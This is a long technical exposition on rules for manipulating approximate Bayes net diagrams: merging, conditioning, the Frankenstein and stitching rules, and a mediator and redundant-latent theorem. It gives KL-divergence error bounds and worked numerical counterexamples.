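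Evans traces such inequality constraints back to Bell's 1964 paper. He also shows that ordinary graphs can't represent every marginal, however many types of edge they have, so he uses hypergraphs, in which one edge can join all the children of a removed variable. These results mean that a proof can't infer from the independencies alone that a suitable U exists, though it can still safely remove a variable.

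### From marginals back to the whole

Small errors in the marginals don't bound the error of the joint distribution either. In the earlier parity triple, every pair of variables is independent, but the joint error is 1 bit. If we sum out C, the chain rule splits that bit into 0 for the marginal of A and B and 1 for the discarded term, which compares C's distribution given A and B with its marginal distribution.

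Checking larger subsets doesn't help. Toss n − 1 fair coins and set one more coin so that the total number of heads is even. Any n − 1 of the n coins are independent, but treating all n as independent gives an error of 1 bit.

### Merging and expanding

Merging replaces X and Y with a single node (X,Y) that inherits all their incoming and outgoing arrows. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* lists this among its bookkeeping rules and states that it doesn't increase the error, provided it creates no loop. Merging creates a loop when a directed path runs from one of the two variables to the other through a third. For example, merging A and C in A → B → C would create one.

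To prove the rule, first add arrows until X and Y are linked and have the same outside parents S and the same children. This can't raise the error. Their two factors now multiply to

P(X|S) · P(Y|X,S) = P(X,Y|S),

which is the factor of the merged node, so the merging itself changes nothing.

Under the noisy copies, merging B and C in the diagram with no arrows reduces the error by I(B;C), from 1.8384 bits to I(A;B,C) = 0.9787 bits. Under the parity triple, the same merge leaves the error at 1 bit. As with adding arrows, a lower error may only mean that the diagram now rules out fewer distributions. For example, merging B and C in the chain A → B → C leaves A → (B,C), which every distribution satisfies.

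The reverse operation expands a merged node into a fully connected group. Every member gets all the node's incoming arrows, and every child of the node gets an arrow from every member. This uses the same equation from right to left, so the error doesn't change. The members can go in any order because they have the same outside parents.

Expansion doesn't undo a merge. If we start from three variables with no arrows, merging B and C and then expanding gives a diagram with an arrow B → C, because the merged node doesn't encode whether they are independent. Similarly, when Λ mediates between two batches of die rolls, X1 and X2, the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 doesn't restrict how the rolls within one batch depend on each other given Λ.

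### Introducing a variable

A diagram that omits W is a claim about the marginal distribution of the other variables, V. Adding W last, with an arrow to it from every variable in V, leaves the error unchanged. This multiplies both P(V) and the diagram's product by P(W|V), which cancels in their ratio.

If W gets arrows only from a subset T of the other variables, the error rises by I(W; other variables | T). This term is zero if W was generated from T with independent randomness, but in general bounding it requires a separate premise. In the parity triple, for example, A and B exactly satisfy the diagram with no arrow between them. Adding C with arrows from both A and B keeps the error at zero, but adding it with an arrow from A alone raises the error to I(C;B|A) = 1 bit.

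The direction of the arrows matters too. Introducing C as a parent of both coins gives A ← C → B, which is off by 1 bit, like the chain in the reordering counterexample. So a proof can't assume that two independent variables remain independent after conditioning on a third.

The reader whose attempted proof exposed the reordering mistake proposed both expansion and introduction in the same discussion, so that diagrams over different variables could be rewritten over the same set. The reader also sketched how the post's stitching rule might follow from these two rules.

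### Conditioning on a variable or on an event

The errors of natural latents already involve conditioning on variables. Such an error is an average over the variable's values:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(z) · I(X;Y|Z=z).

If I(X;Y|Z), the average of I(X;Y|Z=z) over z, is at most ε, and one value z has probability p, then I(X;Y|Z=z) is at most ε/p for that value. This isn't a linear error bound in the sense used here, because the constant 1/p depends on the distribution.

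The factor 1/p is unavoidable. Suppose Z is 1 with probability 0.001. When Z is 1, X and Y are copies of one fair coin, and otherwise they are independent fair coins. Then I(X;Y|Z) is 0.001 bits, but I(X;Y|Z=1) is 1 bit. A latent can therefore have a tiny mediation error and still not mediate between X and Y at all at one of its rarer values.

A statement about most values of Z is safer. If the conditional error averages ε over Z, the probability that it exceeds t is at most ε/t. For example, if the average is 0.0001 bits, the error exceeds 0.01 bits with probability at most 1%.

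The same bound covers any event E of probability p. Let R again be the product that the diagram prescribes, with error ε. Introduce a yes/no variable that records whether E happened, which costs nothing, and apply the chain rule for KL divergence to it. This gives

D( P(·|E) ‖ R(·|E) ) ≤ ε/p.

If every distribution that exactly satisfies the original diagram also satisfies the new diagram after conditioning on E, then by factorization transfer, P conditioned on E satisfies the new diagram to within ε/p.

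That proviso can fail even when ε is zero, because conditioning can create dependence. The noisy copies satisfy B ← A → C exactly. Suppose we condition on B and C being different, which has probability p = 0.0198. Exactly one of them has then flipped, and each is equally likely to have done so, so given A, B determines C. The mediation error rises from 0 to 1 bit, although dividing the original error by p still gives 0. Mixed graphs also have a notation for this. According to *Iterative Conditional Fitting for Gaussian Ancestral Graph Models* (2012), marginalizing introduces two-headed arrows, while conditioning on selection variables introduces undirected edges.

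## Combining diagrams over the same variables: the Frankenstein rule

The rules so far each start from a single diagram, but proofs about natural latents usually start from several, since redundancy alone takes two. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* introduces the *Frankenstein rule*, which builds a new diagram from parts of old ones.

Suppose P satisfies several diagrams over the same variables, and the diagrams have a shared order, meaning an ordering of the variables in which no arrow of any diagram points backwards. If we build a new diagram by choosing an old diagram for each variable and copying that variable's incoming arrows from it, P satisfies the new diagram too.

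The exact version follows from the chain rule, by which P is a product of factors P(Xᵢ | all earlier variables). In each factor, we can replace "all earlier variables" with the parents of Xᵢ in any of the old diagrams. Each replacement leaves the other factors unchanged, so we can choose a diagram separately for each factor.

### An example with four variables

Let A, B and C be the noisy copies, and add a fourth variable D, which copies C with an independent 1% chance of a flip. We can think of a yes-or-no message that A passes to B and C, and that C passes on to D. Now take two diagrams that are both slightly wrong about this:

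- Diagram 1 is the chain A → B → C → D.
- Diagram 2 is C ← A → B → D.

The chain fits only the order A, B, C, D, which diagram 2 also fits. In this order, the errors split up as follows.

| Variable | Parents in diagram 1 | Error term (bits) | Parents in diagram 2 | Error term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| C | B | I(C;A∣B) = 0.0595 | A | I(C;B∣A) = 0 |
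| D | C | I(D;A,B∣C) = 0 | B | I(D;A,C∣B) = 0.1106 |
| Total | | 0.0595 | | 0.1106 |

Only C and D have different parents in the two diagrams, so there are four ways to choose, and two of them reproduce the original diagrams. If we take C's parent from diagram 2 and D's from diagram 1, we get B ← A → C → D. We generated the variables from this diagram, so its error is zero. The opposite choice makes B the parent of both C and D, and its error is 0.0595 + 0.1106 = 0.1701 bits.

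One of the new diagrams is therefore better than both premises, and the other is worse than both. Neither premise implies the better one by itself, because the chain doesn't make B and C independent given A, and diagram 2 doesn't make D independent of A and B given C.

In the comments under the 2023 post, one of its authors suggested a use for this rule. If two groups of scientists studied the same system and arrived at different diagrams, we could combine the diagrams in whichever way keeps the fewest arrows.

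### The two error bounds

The bookkeeping theorem doesn't cover rules with several premises, so the approximate Frankenstein rule needs its own proof. Kenig and Suciu found an implication among independence statements over only four variables that holds exactly but has no linear error bound (cited in Kenig 2021, *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*).

Number the variables X₁ to Xₙ in the shared order, and let t(i,j) be the error term of variable Xᵢ in diagram j:

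t(i,j) = H(Xᵢ | parents in diagram j) − H(Xᵢ | X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁).

Because the order fits diagram j, adding up t(i,j) over all the variables gives that diagram's total error. Now let s(i) be the diagram from which we take the parents of Xᵢ. All the arrows in the new diagram point forwards in the same order, so it has no loop and its error splits up in the same way. The term for Xᵢ depends only on its parents and on the variables before it, and both are the same as in diagram s(i). So

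error of the new diagram = Σᵢ t(i,s(i)).

This is an equality, but in a proof we usually have only upper bounds on the terms. The sum of the chosen bounds is then an upper bound on the new error, and it is the tighter of the two bounds in the post.

The looser one needs only the total error of each premise. No term is negative, so each chosen term is at most the sum of that variable's terms over all the diagrams. Adding these up gives

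error of the new diagram ≤ ε₁ + … + εₘ

for m premises with errors ε₁ to εₘ. Wentworth and Lorell prove this version in the appendix of their 2025 paper. The Frankenstein rule thus survives approximation with K = 1.

The worse of the two new diagrams above has an error of exactly ε₁ + ε₂, so we can't improve the looser bound in general if we know only the totals. That bound is loose because it counts terms that the new diagram doesn't use. With two premises, every choice has an opposite that takes each variable's term from the other premise, and the errors of the two resulting diagrams always add up to ε₁ + ε₂. If we knew every term, we could pick the smallest one for each variable, and the resulting error would be no larger than that of the best premise.

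We can often find the individual terms without extra work. A three-variable chain or fork has only one missing arrow, so its whole error belongs to the later of the two unlinked variables. If the new diagram takes that variable's parents from another premise, the chain or fork adds nothing to the new diagram's error. The individual terms also help when a proof combines the same diagrams repeatedly. As long as the variable order stays the same, the final error is the sum of one term per variable, however many times we recombine the diagrams, whereas the looser bound adds a premise's whole error each time we use it.

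Each term is an average over the values of the earlier variables. The tighter bound in the original post omitted this average, as a reader pointed out. Without it, the bound on a term would have to hold for each combination of earlier values, including very rare ones, which is much more than the proof requires.

### Using one order for all the terms

A diagram's individual error terms can depend on the order of the variables, even though their total does not. We therefore have to compute all the terms in a single shared order, or the tighter bound can be false.

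For the parity triple, the diagram with no arrows has a total error of 1 bit, all of which comes from whichever variable is last in the ordering. Combining three copies of this diagram, with A's parents taken from the first, B's from the second and C's from the third, gives the same diagram again, because no variable has any parents.

Suppose we compute the first copy's terms in the order A, B, C, the second's in the order B, C, A, and the third's in the order C, A, B. Each variable comes first in the copy from which we take its parents, so all three chosen terms are zero. The sum is then zero, which would mean that the variables are exactly independent, but the variables' joint error is 1 bit. If we use the order A, B, C throughout, C's term is 1 bit and the sum is correct.

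### What can go wrong without a shared order

The parity triple satisfies two collider diagrams exactly:

- A → B ← C has error I(A;C) = 0.
- A → C ← B has error I(A;B) = 0.

The first diagram requires C to come before B and the second requires B to come before C, so they have no shared order. If we take B's parents from the first diagram and C's from the second, B and C point at each other. The result contains a loop, so it isn't a Bayes net.

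The opposite choice also fails, although it creates no loop. Taking B's parents from the second diagram and C's from the first leaves a diagram with no arrows, whose error is 1 bit. Both premises are exact, so their errors can't bound the result's error. We therefore have to check that the premises share an order before we combine them, because checking the finished diagram for loops would miss this case.

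The proof fails at the individual terms. In the first diagram, C has no parents because it is independent of A. That diagram doesn't imply that C is independent of A and B together, which we'd need to know if C came last.

Rewriting a premise sometimes gives it the right order. Rerooting a tree or reversing a covered arrow leaves the error bound unchanged. We can reverse other arrows with the repaired reversal, but this can discard the independence we wanted to use, as it does for both of these colliders.

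Kenig proves that a linear bound holds even without a shared order when all the premises are unconditional independencies. If such premises imply that X and Y are independent given Z, then I(X;Y|Z) is at most |X|·|Y| times the sum of the premise errors, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of variables in X and Y. The collider example is consistent with this, because pairwise independencies don't imply joint independence even when they are exact.

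### Why the diagrams must cover the same variables

The parity triple also shows what happens if a proof mixes diagrams over different variables. Take one diagram over A and B and another over A and C, both with no arrows. Each is exact. If we take B's parents from the first and C's from the second, we again get the diagram over all three variables with no arrows, which has an error of 1 bit.

To apply the rule properly, we must first add the missing variable to each diagram, with arrows from both of the others. This gives the two collider diagrams, which we can't combine because they have no shared order.

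*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* leaves the same-variables condition implicit, which misled at least one reader. In the comments, the reader suspected the rule might be invalid, but later realized they had applied it to diagrams with different variables.

### Choosing between parent sets

The rule lets us choose one diagram's parent set for each variable, but it doesn't let us keep only the parents that several diagrams share.

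This mistake is easy to make with the redundancy diagrams X1 → X2 → Λ and X2 → X1 → Λ. They have no shared order as drawn, but we can reroot the first one at X2 to get X1 ← X2 → Λ. Both then fit the order X2, X1, Λ. X1 has the parent X2 in both diagrams, while Λ has the parent X2 in the first and X1 in the second.

We can't use the rule to drop both arrows into Λ, even though each diagram omits one of them. We have to choose one diagram's parent set for Λ, and either choice just gives back one of the premises. With B and C from the noisy copies as the observables and A as the latent, each redundancy diagram has an error of only 0.0595 bits, because either copy predicts A almost as well as both do. Dropping both arrows would treat A as independent of the copies and give an error of I(A;B,C) = 0.9787 bits.

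By contrast, taking the union of the parent sets is always safe, because it amounts to choosing one of the sets and then adding arrows from earlier variables.

### Joint independence

The *joint independence rule* is an important special case. If each of n variables is independent of all the others taken together, then all n are jointly independent. The 2023 post uses three dice rolls as its example. Each roll is independent of the other two taken together, so P is the product of the three separate distributions.

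The post leaves the derivation from the Frankenstein rule as an exercise, which a reader solved in the comments. In premise i, Xᵢ has no arrows, and all the other variables are merged into a single node. The premises therefore have different nodes, so we first expand each merged node into a fully connected group. Its members can go in any order, so we can give every premise the same order, X₁, …, Xₙ. We then take the parents of each Xᵢ from premise i, where it has none, so the resulting diagram has no arrows.

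The error of premise i is I(Xᵢ; all the others), so the looser bound is the sum of these n quantities. For the tighter bound, the term for Xᵢ in premise i is I(Xᵢ; X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁), because only the variables before Xᵢ count. For the parity triple in the order A, B, C, the terms are:

| Premise | Term for A | Term for B | Term for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A independent of (B,C) | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
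| B independent of (A,C) | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| C independent of (A,B) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |

The new diagram uses only the terms in bold. The looser bound is 3 bits, the tighter bound is 1 bit, and the true joint error is 1 bit. The same constraint, that the number of ones is even, violates all three premises, and the looser bound includes the resulting error three times.

The tighter bound is exact in this case, because the sum of the terms I(Xᵢ; X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁) always equals the joint error, which information theorists call the *total correlation*. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) derive this formula in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* and note that it holds for any ordering of the variables. They also show that the looser bound, the sum of the premise errors, equals the total correlation plus the *binding entropy*. The binding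 entropy is the joint entropy minus Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others), and it measures the randomness that two or more variables share.

| Distribution | Sum of premise errors (bits) | Joint error (bits) | Binding entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity triple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy copies | 2.8171 | 1.8384 | 0.9787 |
| n coins with even parity | n | 1 | n − 1 |
| n copies of one fair coin | n | n − 1 | 1 |

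With many variables, the looser bound can therefore be too large by a factor of n, or it can be almost exact. It is much tighter for distributions that satisfy a tree diagram. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) proves that the binding entropy of such a distribution never exceeds its total correlation, so the sum of the premise errors is at most twice the joint error. For the noisy copies, which satisfy a tree, the sum is about 1.53 times the joint error.

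We can also improve the looser bound without knowing any of the individual terms. The first variable in the order always has a term of zero, and every other variable's term is at most its premise error. Since we can choose the order, we can put the variable with the largest premise error first and leave that error out. If we put it last instead, its term is its entire premise error, so the joint error can't be smaller than that. Together these give

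largest εᵢ ≤ joint error ≤ (sum of all εᵢ) − largest εᵢ.

For the parity triple, this puts the joint error between 1 and 2 bits. For the noisy copies, the upper limit is 2.8171 − 0.9787 = 1.8384 bits, which equals the exact joint error.

With enough variables, the joint error can be large even when every premise error is small. Consider 1000 copies of a single coin flip that lands heads 1% of the time. Each copy has only 0.0808 bits of information about the others, but the joint error is 999 × 0.0808, or about 80.7 bits. This still fits the definition of a linear bound, because the bound is linear in the sum of the premise errors, which grows with the number of premises. But in a proof about a thousand observables, premises that each hold to within ε can give a conclusion that holds only to within 999ε.

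The rule also works conditionally on a latent. Suppose each Xᵢ is independent of all the other observables given Λ, with error εᵢ = I(Xᵢ; all the others | Λ). Put Λ first in the shared order and give it an arrow to every observable in every premise. The same choice of parents then produces the mediation diagram, with an arrow from Λ to each Xᵢ and no others. Its error is

Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁ | Λ),

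and the upper and lower limits above apply to it unchanged. A proof can therefore establish mediation by checking the observables one at a time against all the rest.

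## Joining diagrams over different variables: the stitching rule

The Frankenstein rule only combines diagrams over the same variables, but people often model different parts of a system separately. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a control system, with one Bayes net for its internals and another for its environment. Both nets include the sensors and actuators, and the *stitching rule* joins the nets at these shared variables to form a single diagram.

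A thermostat is a simple case. Room is whether the room is cold, Sensor is the thermometer reading, Controller is the thermostat's internal state, and Heater is whether the heating is on. The engineer who built the thermostat has the diagram

Sensor → Controller → Heater,

and the owner of the room, who has never opened the box, has

Room → Sensor → Heater.

We would like to conclude that Room → Sensor → Controller → Heater.

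### The conditions

Let M be the set of variables that appear in both diagrams. The left diagram covers M and a set A, and the right diagram covers M and a set B. In the thermostat, A is Controller, B is Room, and M is Sensor and Heater. Each diagram describes a marginal distribution of the same P. The rule has three conditions:

- M is a Markov blanket between A and B, so A and B are independent given M. The error of this premise is I(A;B|M).
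- No M-variable has both an A-parent in the left diagram and a B-parent in the right one.
- The two diagrams have a shared order that covers all the variables.

In the stitched diagram, A-variables keep their parents from the left diagram and B-variables keep theirs from the right. An M-variable with an A-parent takes all its parents from the left diagram, and one with a B-parent takes them from the right. An M-variable with neither can take its parents from either diagram.

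For the thermostat, Sensor has Room as a parent, so it takes its parents from the right diagram. Heater has Controller as a parent, so it takes its parents from the left. The order Room, Sensor, Controller, Heater fits both diagrams, and the result is the chain we wanted.

With errors ε_L and ε_R for the left and right diagrams, the post's bound is

error of the stitched diagram ≤ ε_L + ε_R + I(A;B|M).

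### Proof of the bound

We first replace P with P(A|M) · P(B|M) · P(M), which equals P(A,M) · P(B,M) / P(M). The divergence from P to this product is I(A;B|M), by the definition of conditional mutual information.

Next, replace P(A,M) with L, the product that the left diagram prescribes, and P(B,M) with R, the product for the right diagram. These replacements add ε_L and ε_R exactly, because each error is the average of the logarithm of the corresponding ratio. So

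ε_L + ε_R + I(A;B|M) = E log [ P(A,B,M) · P(M) / (L · R) ].

The right-hand side isn't yet the error of a diagram, because L · R contains two factors for every M-variable, one from each diagram, and the stitched diagram uses only one of them. Let S be the product of the factors that the stitched diagram uses and W the product of the rest, so that L · R = S · W.

The condition on parents ensures that W involves only M-variables. If an M-variable takes its parents from the left diagram, its leftover factor comes from the right diagram, where it has no B-parents. The same holds with the sides swapped.

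The shared order ensures that W is a probability distribution. W has one factor for each M-variable, conditional only on M-variables that come earlier in the order, so its values add up to 1. For the same reason, the stitched diagram has no loop. We can now split the logarithm into two divergences and rearrange:

error of the stitched diagram = ε_L + ε_R + I(A;B|M) − D( P(M) ‖ W ).

The last divergence can't be negative, so dropping it gives the bound. The post proves the bound the same way, but doesn't explain why W is normalized. Stitching therefore keeps an error bound with K = 1, provided we count the blanket condition as one of the premises.

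As a numerical example of the bound, suppose the thermostat has a hidden second thermometer that the controller uses instead of Sensor. Room is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Sensor and Controller each copy Room with an independent 1% chance of flipping the value, and Heater copies Controller with a further 1% chance of a flip.

| Premise or conclusion | Error term | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor → Controller → Heater | I(Heater; Sensor ∣ Controller) | 0 |
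| Room → Sensor → Heater | I(Heater; Room ∣ Sensor) | 0.0511 |
| Sensor and Heater form a blanket | I(Controller; Room ∣ Sensor, Heater) | 0.0084 |
| Room → Sensor → Controller → Heater | I(Controller; Room ∣ Sensor) | 0.0595 |

The engineer's diagram is still exact, and most of the error comes from the owner's diagram. The three premise errors add up to exactly the error of the stitched diagram, because the product of the leftover factors, P(Sensor) and P(Heater|Sensor), is the true distribution of M.

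### The parity triple reaches the bound

In the parity triple with C as the blanket between A and B, the left diagram contains A and C, the right contains B and C, and neither has an arrow. Both are exact, but the stitched diagram has no arrows either, so it is off by 1 bit, as before.

The bound is also 1 bit, and all of it comes from the blanket condition, since I(A;B|C) = 1. In the version with strings of n coin flips, the blanket error and the stitched error are both n bits.

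So we can't omit the blanket condition or multiply its error by less than 1. The two partial diagrams contain no information about how A and B interact once C is known.

The bound is an equality whenever the blanket M is a single variable. M has no parents in at least one of the two diagrams, so we can choose P(M) as the leftover factor. The rule requires this choice if M has parents in the other diagram.

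The bound can exceed the stitched diagram's actual error only if there are at least two blanket variables. For example, suppose M1 and M2 are copies of one fair coin, A and B are constants, and neither diagram has any arrows. Each diagram has an error of 1 bit and the blanket condition holds exactly, so the bound is 2 bits. The stitched diagram's error is only 1 bit, because the error from treating M1 and M2 as independent occurs once in that diagram but is counted twice in the bound.

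### Dropping the other two conditions

Both of the conditions on the diagrams are necessary in general, even when all the premises are exact.

For the condition on parents, we call the original coin M and its two noisy copies A and B. M is an exact blanket. The diagrams A → M and B → M are also exact, since neither leaves out an arrow. But M has a parent on each side. If we keep only A as its parent, the joined diagram treats B as independent of A and M and has an error of 0.9192 bits. If we keep both parents, we get the collider A → M ← B, which has an error of 0.8597 bits, as we found earlier.

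Reversing B → M before stitching fixes this. The arrow is covered, so reversing it adds no error, and stitching then gives the correct chain A → M → B.

For the shared order, let M1 and M2 be copies of one fair coin again, with A and B constant. The diagrams

A → M1 → M2 and B → M2 → M1

are exact, and so is the blanket condition. M1 has an A-parent and M2 has a B-parent, so the parent choices give a diagram whose only arrows are A → M1 and B → M2. It has no loop, but it makes the two copies independent, which is wrong by 1 bit. In the proof, the leftover product is W = P(M2|M1) · P(M1|M2). This equals 1 when the copies are both heads and 1 when they are both tails, so it adds up to 2. The "divergence" from P(M) to W comes out at −1 bit, and dropping it no longer gives an upper bound.

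As in the Frankenstein rule, checking the finished diagram for loops isn't enough, because the proof also requires the leftover factors to be free of loops.

That is also true without a shared order if no M-variable has a B-parent. In that case, we can take all the M-variables' parents from the left diagram. The stitched diagram is then the left diagram with the B-variables added below it, and the leftover factors are the M part of the right diagram. Neither can contain a loop, even if the two diagrams order the M-variables differently. The repaired reversal can put any right diagram into this form, though as usual it may discard independencies.

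### A tighter bound that fails

If we know each variable's error term, we can tighten the Frankenstein bound by counting only the terms that belong to the parent sets we use. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* says we can tighten the stitching bound in the same way, but that isn't valid in general.

Suppose the thermostat's sensor is broken and always gives the same reading. The controller has a perfect hidden thermometer, so Controller equals Room, and Heater equals Controller. The premises have the following errors:

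- Sensor → Controller → Heater is exact.
- The blanket condition is exact, because Heater already determines Controller.
- Room → Sensor → Heater is off by 1 bit, all of it at Heater.

The stitched diagram takes Heater's parents from the engineer's diagram. The resulting chain makes Controller independent of Room given a constant, which has an error of 1 bit. If we count only the terms the stitched diagram uses, we leave out the owner's error at Heater and get an incorrect bound of zero.

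The exact equation from the proof gives the correct version. Suppose an M-variable m takes its parents from the left diagram. Its unused term in the right diagram splits into two parts,

[ H(m | right parents) − H(m | earlier M-variables) ] + I( m ; earlier B-variables | earlier M-variables ).

The first part belongs to D(P(M)‖W), which the proof subtracts, so we may drop it. The second part stays in the error. For M-variables that take their parents from the right, the same holds with the sides exchanged. The full error of the stitched diagram is therefore the sum of

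- the terms it uses,
- the blanket error I(A;B|M), and
- the second part of every unused term.

In the example with the noisy hidden thermometer, the second part at Heater is I(Heater;Room|Sensor) = 0.0511 bits. Adding the blanket error of 0.0084 bits gives 0.0595 bits again.

The post's tightening works if the whole blanket comes before all the A- and B-variables in the shared order, because there are then no earlier variables on the other side and the second parts are all zero. Otherwise it may fail. The simpler bound, which counts every term of both diagrams, holds in either case.

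### Stitching as repeated use of the Frankenstein rule

A commenter on the 2023 post argued that stitching isn't really a separate rule. We can introduce the B-variables at the bottom of the left diagram, with arrows from everything else, and do the same for the A-variables in the right diagram. The blanket diagram A ← M → B expands into a diagram over the individual variables. All three diagrams then cover the same variables. The commenter proposed working up from the bottom, alternating bookkeeping and Frankenstein steps and moving the introduced variables up as needed.

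The reader carried this out for the post's main example but only sketched the general case. The reader did not prove the case where variables from the two sides are interleaved with the blanket in the shared order. They expected there would always be enough arrows to move the introduced variables into place, but weren't planning to prove it because stitching already had its own proof. When the reordering rule turned out to be wrong, the reader noted that the corrected rule might settle whether the sketch was right, but the thread ends without a proof.

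The thermostat example already has an interleaved order: Room, Sensor, Controller, Heater. The blanket condition makes Controller independent of Room given Sensor and Heater. But Heater comes after Controller, so the stitched chain needs Controller to be independent of Room given Sensor alone. The blanket condition doesn't imply this, because conditioning on fewer variables can create dependence. We also need the owner's diagram, which makes Heater independent of Room given Sensor.

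The same idea works in general if we remove variables one at a time from the end of the shared order. The last variable has no children in either diagram.

Suppose first that it is an A-variable a, and let A′ be the remaining A-variables. Its error term in the stitched diagram is its term in the left diagram plus I(a;B|A′,M). By the chain rule,

I(A;B|M) = I(A′;B|M) + I(a;B|A′,M),

so the blanket error pays for the extra part, and what is left over is the blanket error for the remaining variables. B-variables work the same way.

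Now suppose the last variable is an M-variable m that takes its parents from the left diagram, and let M′ be the rest of the blanket. Its term in the stitched diagram is its left term plus I(m;B|A,M′). The chain rule, applied in two different orders, gives

I(m;B|A,M′) + I(A;B|M′) = I(m;B|M′) + I(A;B|M).

The first quantity on the left completes the error term for m, and the second is the error of the smaller blanket M′. On the right, I(m;B|M′) is at most the error of m in the right diagram, because m has no B-parents there. The other quantity on the right is the blanket error we started with. So we can delete m and continue with M′ as the blanket. If m takes its parents from the right, we swap the sides. Interleaving makes no difference, because each step requires only that the deleted variable comes last.

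Each step corresponds to moves covered in earlier sections. We combine separate premises only when X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of V given Y and Z, and we conclude that X is independent of Y and V together given Z. To do this with diagrams, we order the variables Z, Y, X, V. One diagram omits only the arrow Y → X, with V added at the bottom. The other omits only X → V. The Frankenstein rule takes X's parents from the first diagram and V's from the second, which gives the independence we want.

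Removing variables in this way shows that each variable is independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents in the stitched diagram. We can write each of these facts as a diagram in the shared order, with all possible arrows into every other variable. We then apply the Frankenstein rule one last time to assemble the stitched diagram.

This closes the gap in the reader's sketch, so for exact diagrams, the Frankenstein rule and bookkeeping can prove anything that stitching can. Another commenter under *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, who was translating the rules into category theory, expected that neither rule would follow from a general set of identities. Even if that is right, assuming the Frankenstein rule would be enough.

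The direct proof is still better for tracking errors. If we add the full error of every premise at each Frankenstein step, we count the blanket error again for each variable we remove, so the bound grows with the number of variables. The chain-rule equations above avoid this by splitting the blanket error among the steps, and they add up to the same bound as the direct proof.

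## A full proof with its error bound: mediators and redundant latents

The main example in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* is a short proof that uses most of the rules covered so far. Two people model the same observables, X1 and X2. The first person's latent, M, mediates between the observables, and the second person's latent, Λ, is redundant across them. (M no longer denotes the Markov blanket from the previous section.) The theorem is that M screens Λ off from the observables, so someone who knows M learns nothing more about them from Λ.

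In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell picture M as a pipe between X1 and X2. Information available at both ends must have gone through the pipe. In their gas example, X1 and X2 are two distant chunks of gas, M is the gas's pressure and temperature, and Λ is whether the temperature is above 50°C. M can contain more than it needs, such as the complete state of one chunk, but Λ can only contain information that both chunks share.

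The theorem has four premises, the last of which is easy to overlook.

| Premise | Diagram | Error |
|---|---|---|
| M mediates between X1 and X2 | X1 ← M → X2 | ε_med = I(X1;X2∣M) |
| X1 adds nothing about Λ to X2 | X1 → X2 → Λ | ε₁ = I(Λ;X1∣X2) |
| X2 adds nothing about Λ to X1 | X2 → X1 → Λ | ε₂ = I(Λ;X2∣X1) |
| The observables are a blanket between the latents | M ← (X1,X2) → Λ | ε_blanket = I(Λ;M∣X1,X2) |

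The conclusion is Λ ← M → (X1,X2), with error I(Λ;X1,X2|M).

### The diagram proof

The first step stitches X1 ← M → X2 to X1 → X2 → Λ at the two observables. The fourth premise supplies the blanket. Λ has no children, so neither observable has a parent on both sides, and the order M, X1, X2, Λ fits both diagrams. The result is

X1 ← M → X2 → Λ.

Its error is exactly ε_med + ε₁ + ε_blanket. The stitching bound holds with equality here because the leftover factors, P(X1) · P(X2|X1), are the true distribution of the observables.

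Next, we add the arrow M → Λ, which can't create a loop and lowers the error by I(Λ;M|X2). M, X2 and Λ are now fully connected, so we reorder them as Λ, M, X2. This step needs care because the post's original reordering rule was wrong. The only other variable, X1, has an arrow from M and no arrows out, so no arrows enter the group. The reordering is therefore valid and leaves the error unchanged.

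The extra arrow lets us put M before both observables. We could have moved Λ to the front without it, because the stitched diagram is a tree, but rerooting gives Λ → X2 → M → X1, where X2 comes before M. The same steps with X1 and X2 swapped would give Λ → X1 → M → X2, so the two diagrams would have no shared order.

After the reordering, X1's only parent is M, while X2 has both M and Λ as parents. Swapping the observables throughout gives a second diagram, in which X2's only parent is M. Both diagrams fit the order Λ, M, X1, X2. The Frankenstein rule takes X1's parents from the first and X2's from the second, which leaves arrows from Λ to M and from M to each observable. By the looser Frankenstein bound, this diagram's error is at most

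2ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε_blanket.

Finally, we merge X1 and X2. No directed path links them, so this creates no loop, and the result is the chain Λ → M → (X1,X2). Rerooting the chain at M gives the conclusion.

For the noisy copies, let B and C be the observables, let M be A, and let Λ be a second version of A drawn from A's distribution given B and C. Mediation and the blanket condition then hold exactly, and each redundancy error is 0.0595 bits.

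| Step | Error of the resulting diagram (bits) |
|---|---|
| Stitch | 0.0595 |
| Add an arrow from M to Λ | 0.0345 |
| Reorder M, C and Λ | 0.0345 |
| Frankenstein, with the mirror-image diagram | 0.0602 |
| Merge B and C | 0.0602 |

The bound is 0.1190 bits, about twice the true error. Most of the slack comes from adding the arrow, which lowers the error of each of the two diagrams by 0.0251 bits. The bound leaves out this reduction because its size depends on the distribution.

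### The same result from the chain rule

With two observables, we can also prove the theorem without diagrams. By the chain rule,

I(Λ;X1,X2|M) = I(Λ;X1|M) + I(Λ;X2|M,X1).

Including X2 alongside Λ in the first term can only increase it, so

I(Λ;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(Λ;X1|M,X2).

This leaves I(Λ;X1|M,X2) and I(Λ;X2|M,X1), which look like the redundancy errors but have M as an extra condition. The blanket premise lets us remove it:

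I(Λ;X1|M,X2) ≤ I(Λ;X1,M|X2) = I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;M|X1,X2).

The same holds with X1 and X2 swapped. Adding everything up gives

I(Λ;X1,X2|M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε_blanket.

This bound is tighter than the diagram bound by one ε_med. The diagram proof leaves its bound unchanged at the final merge, although the merge lowers the error. Before the merge, the error is I(X1;X2|M) + I(Λ;X1,X2|M), and merging removes the first term. Subtracting that term from the diagram bound makes the two bounds agree.

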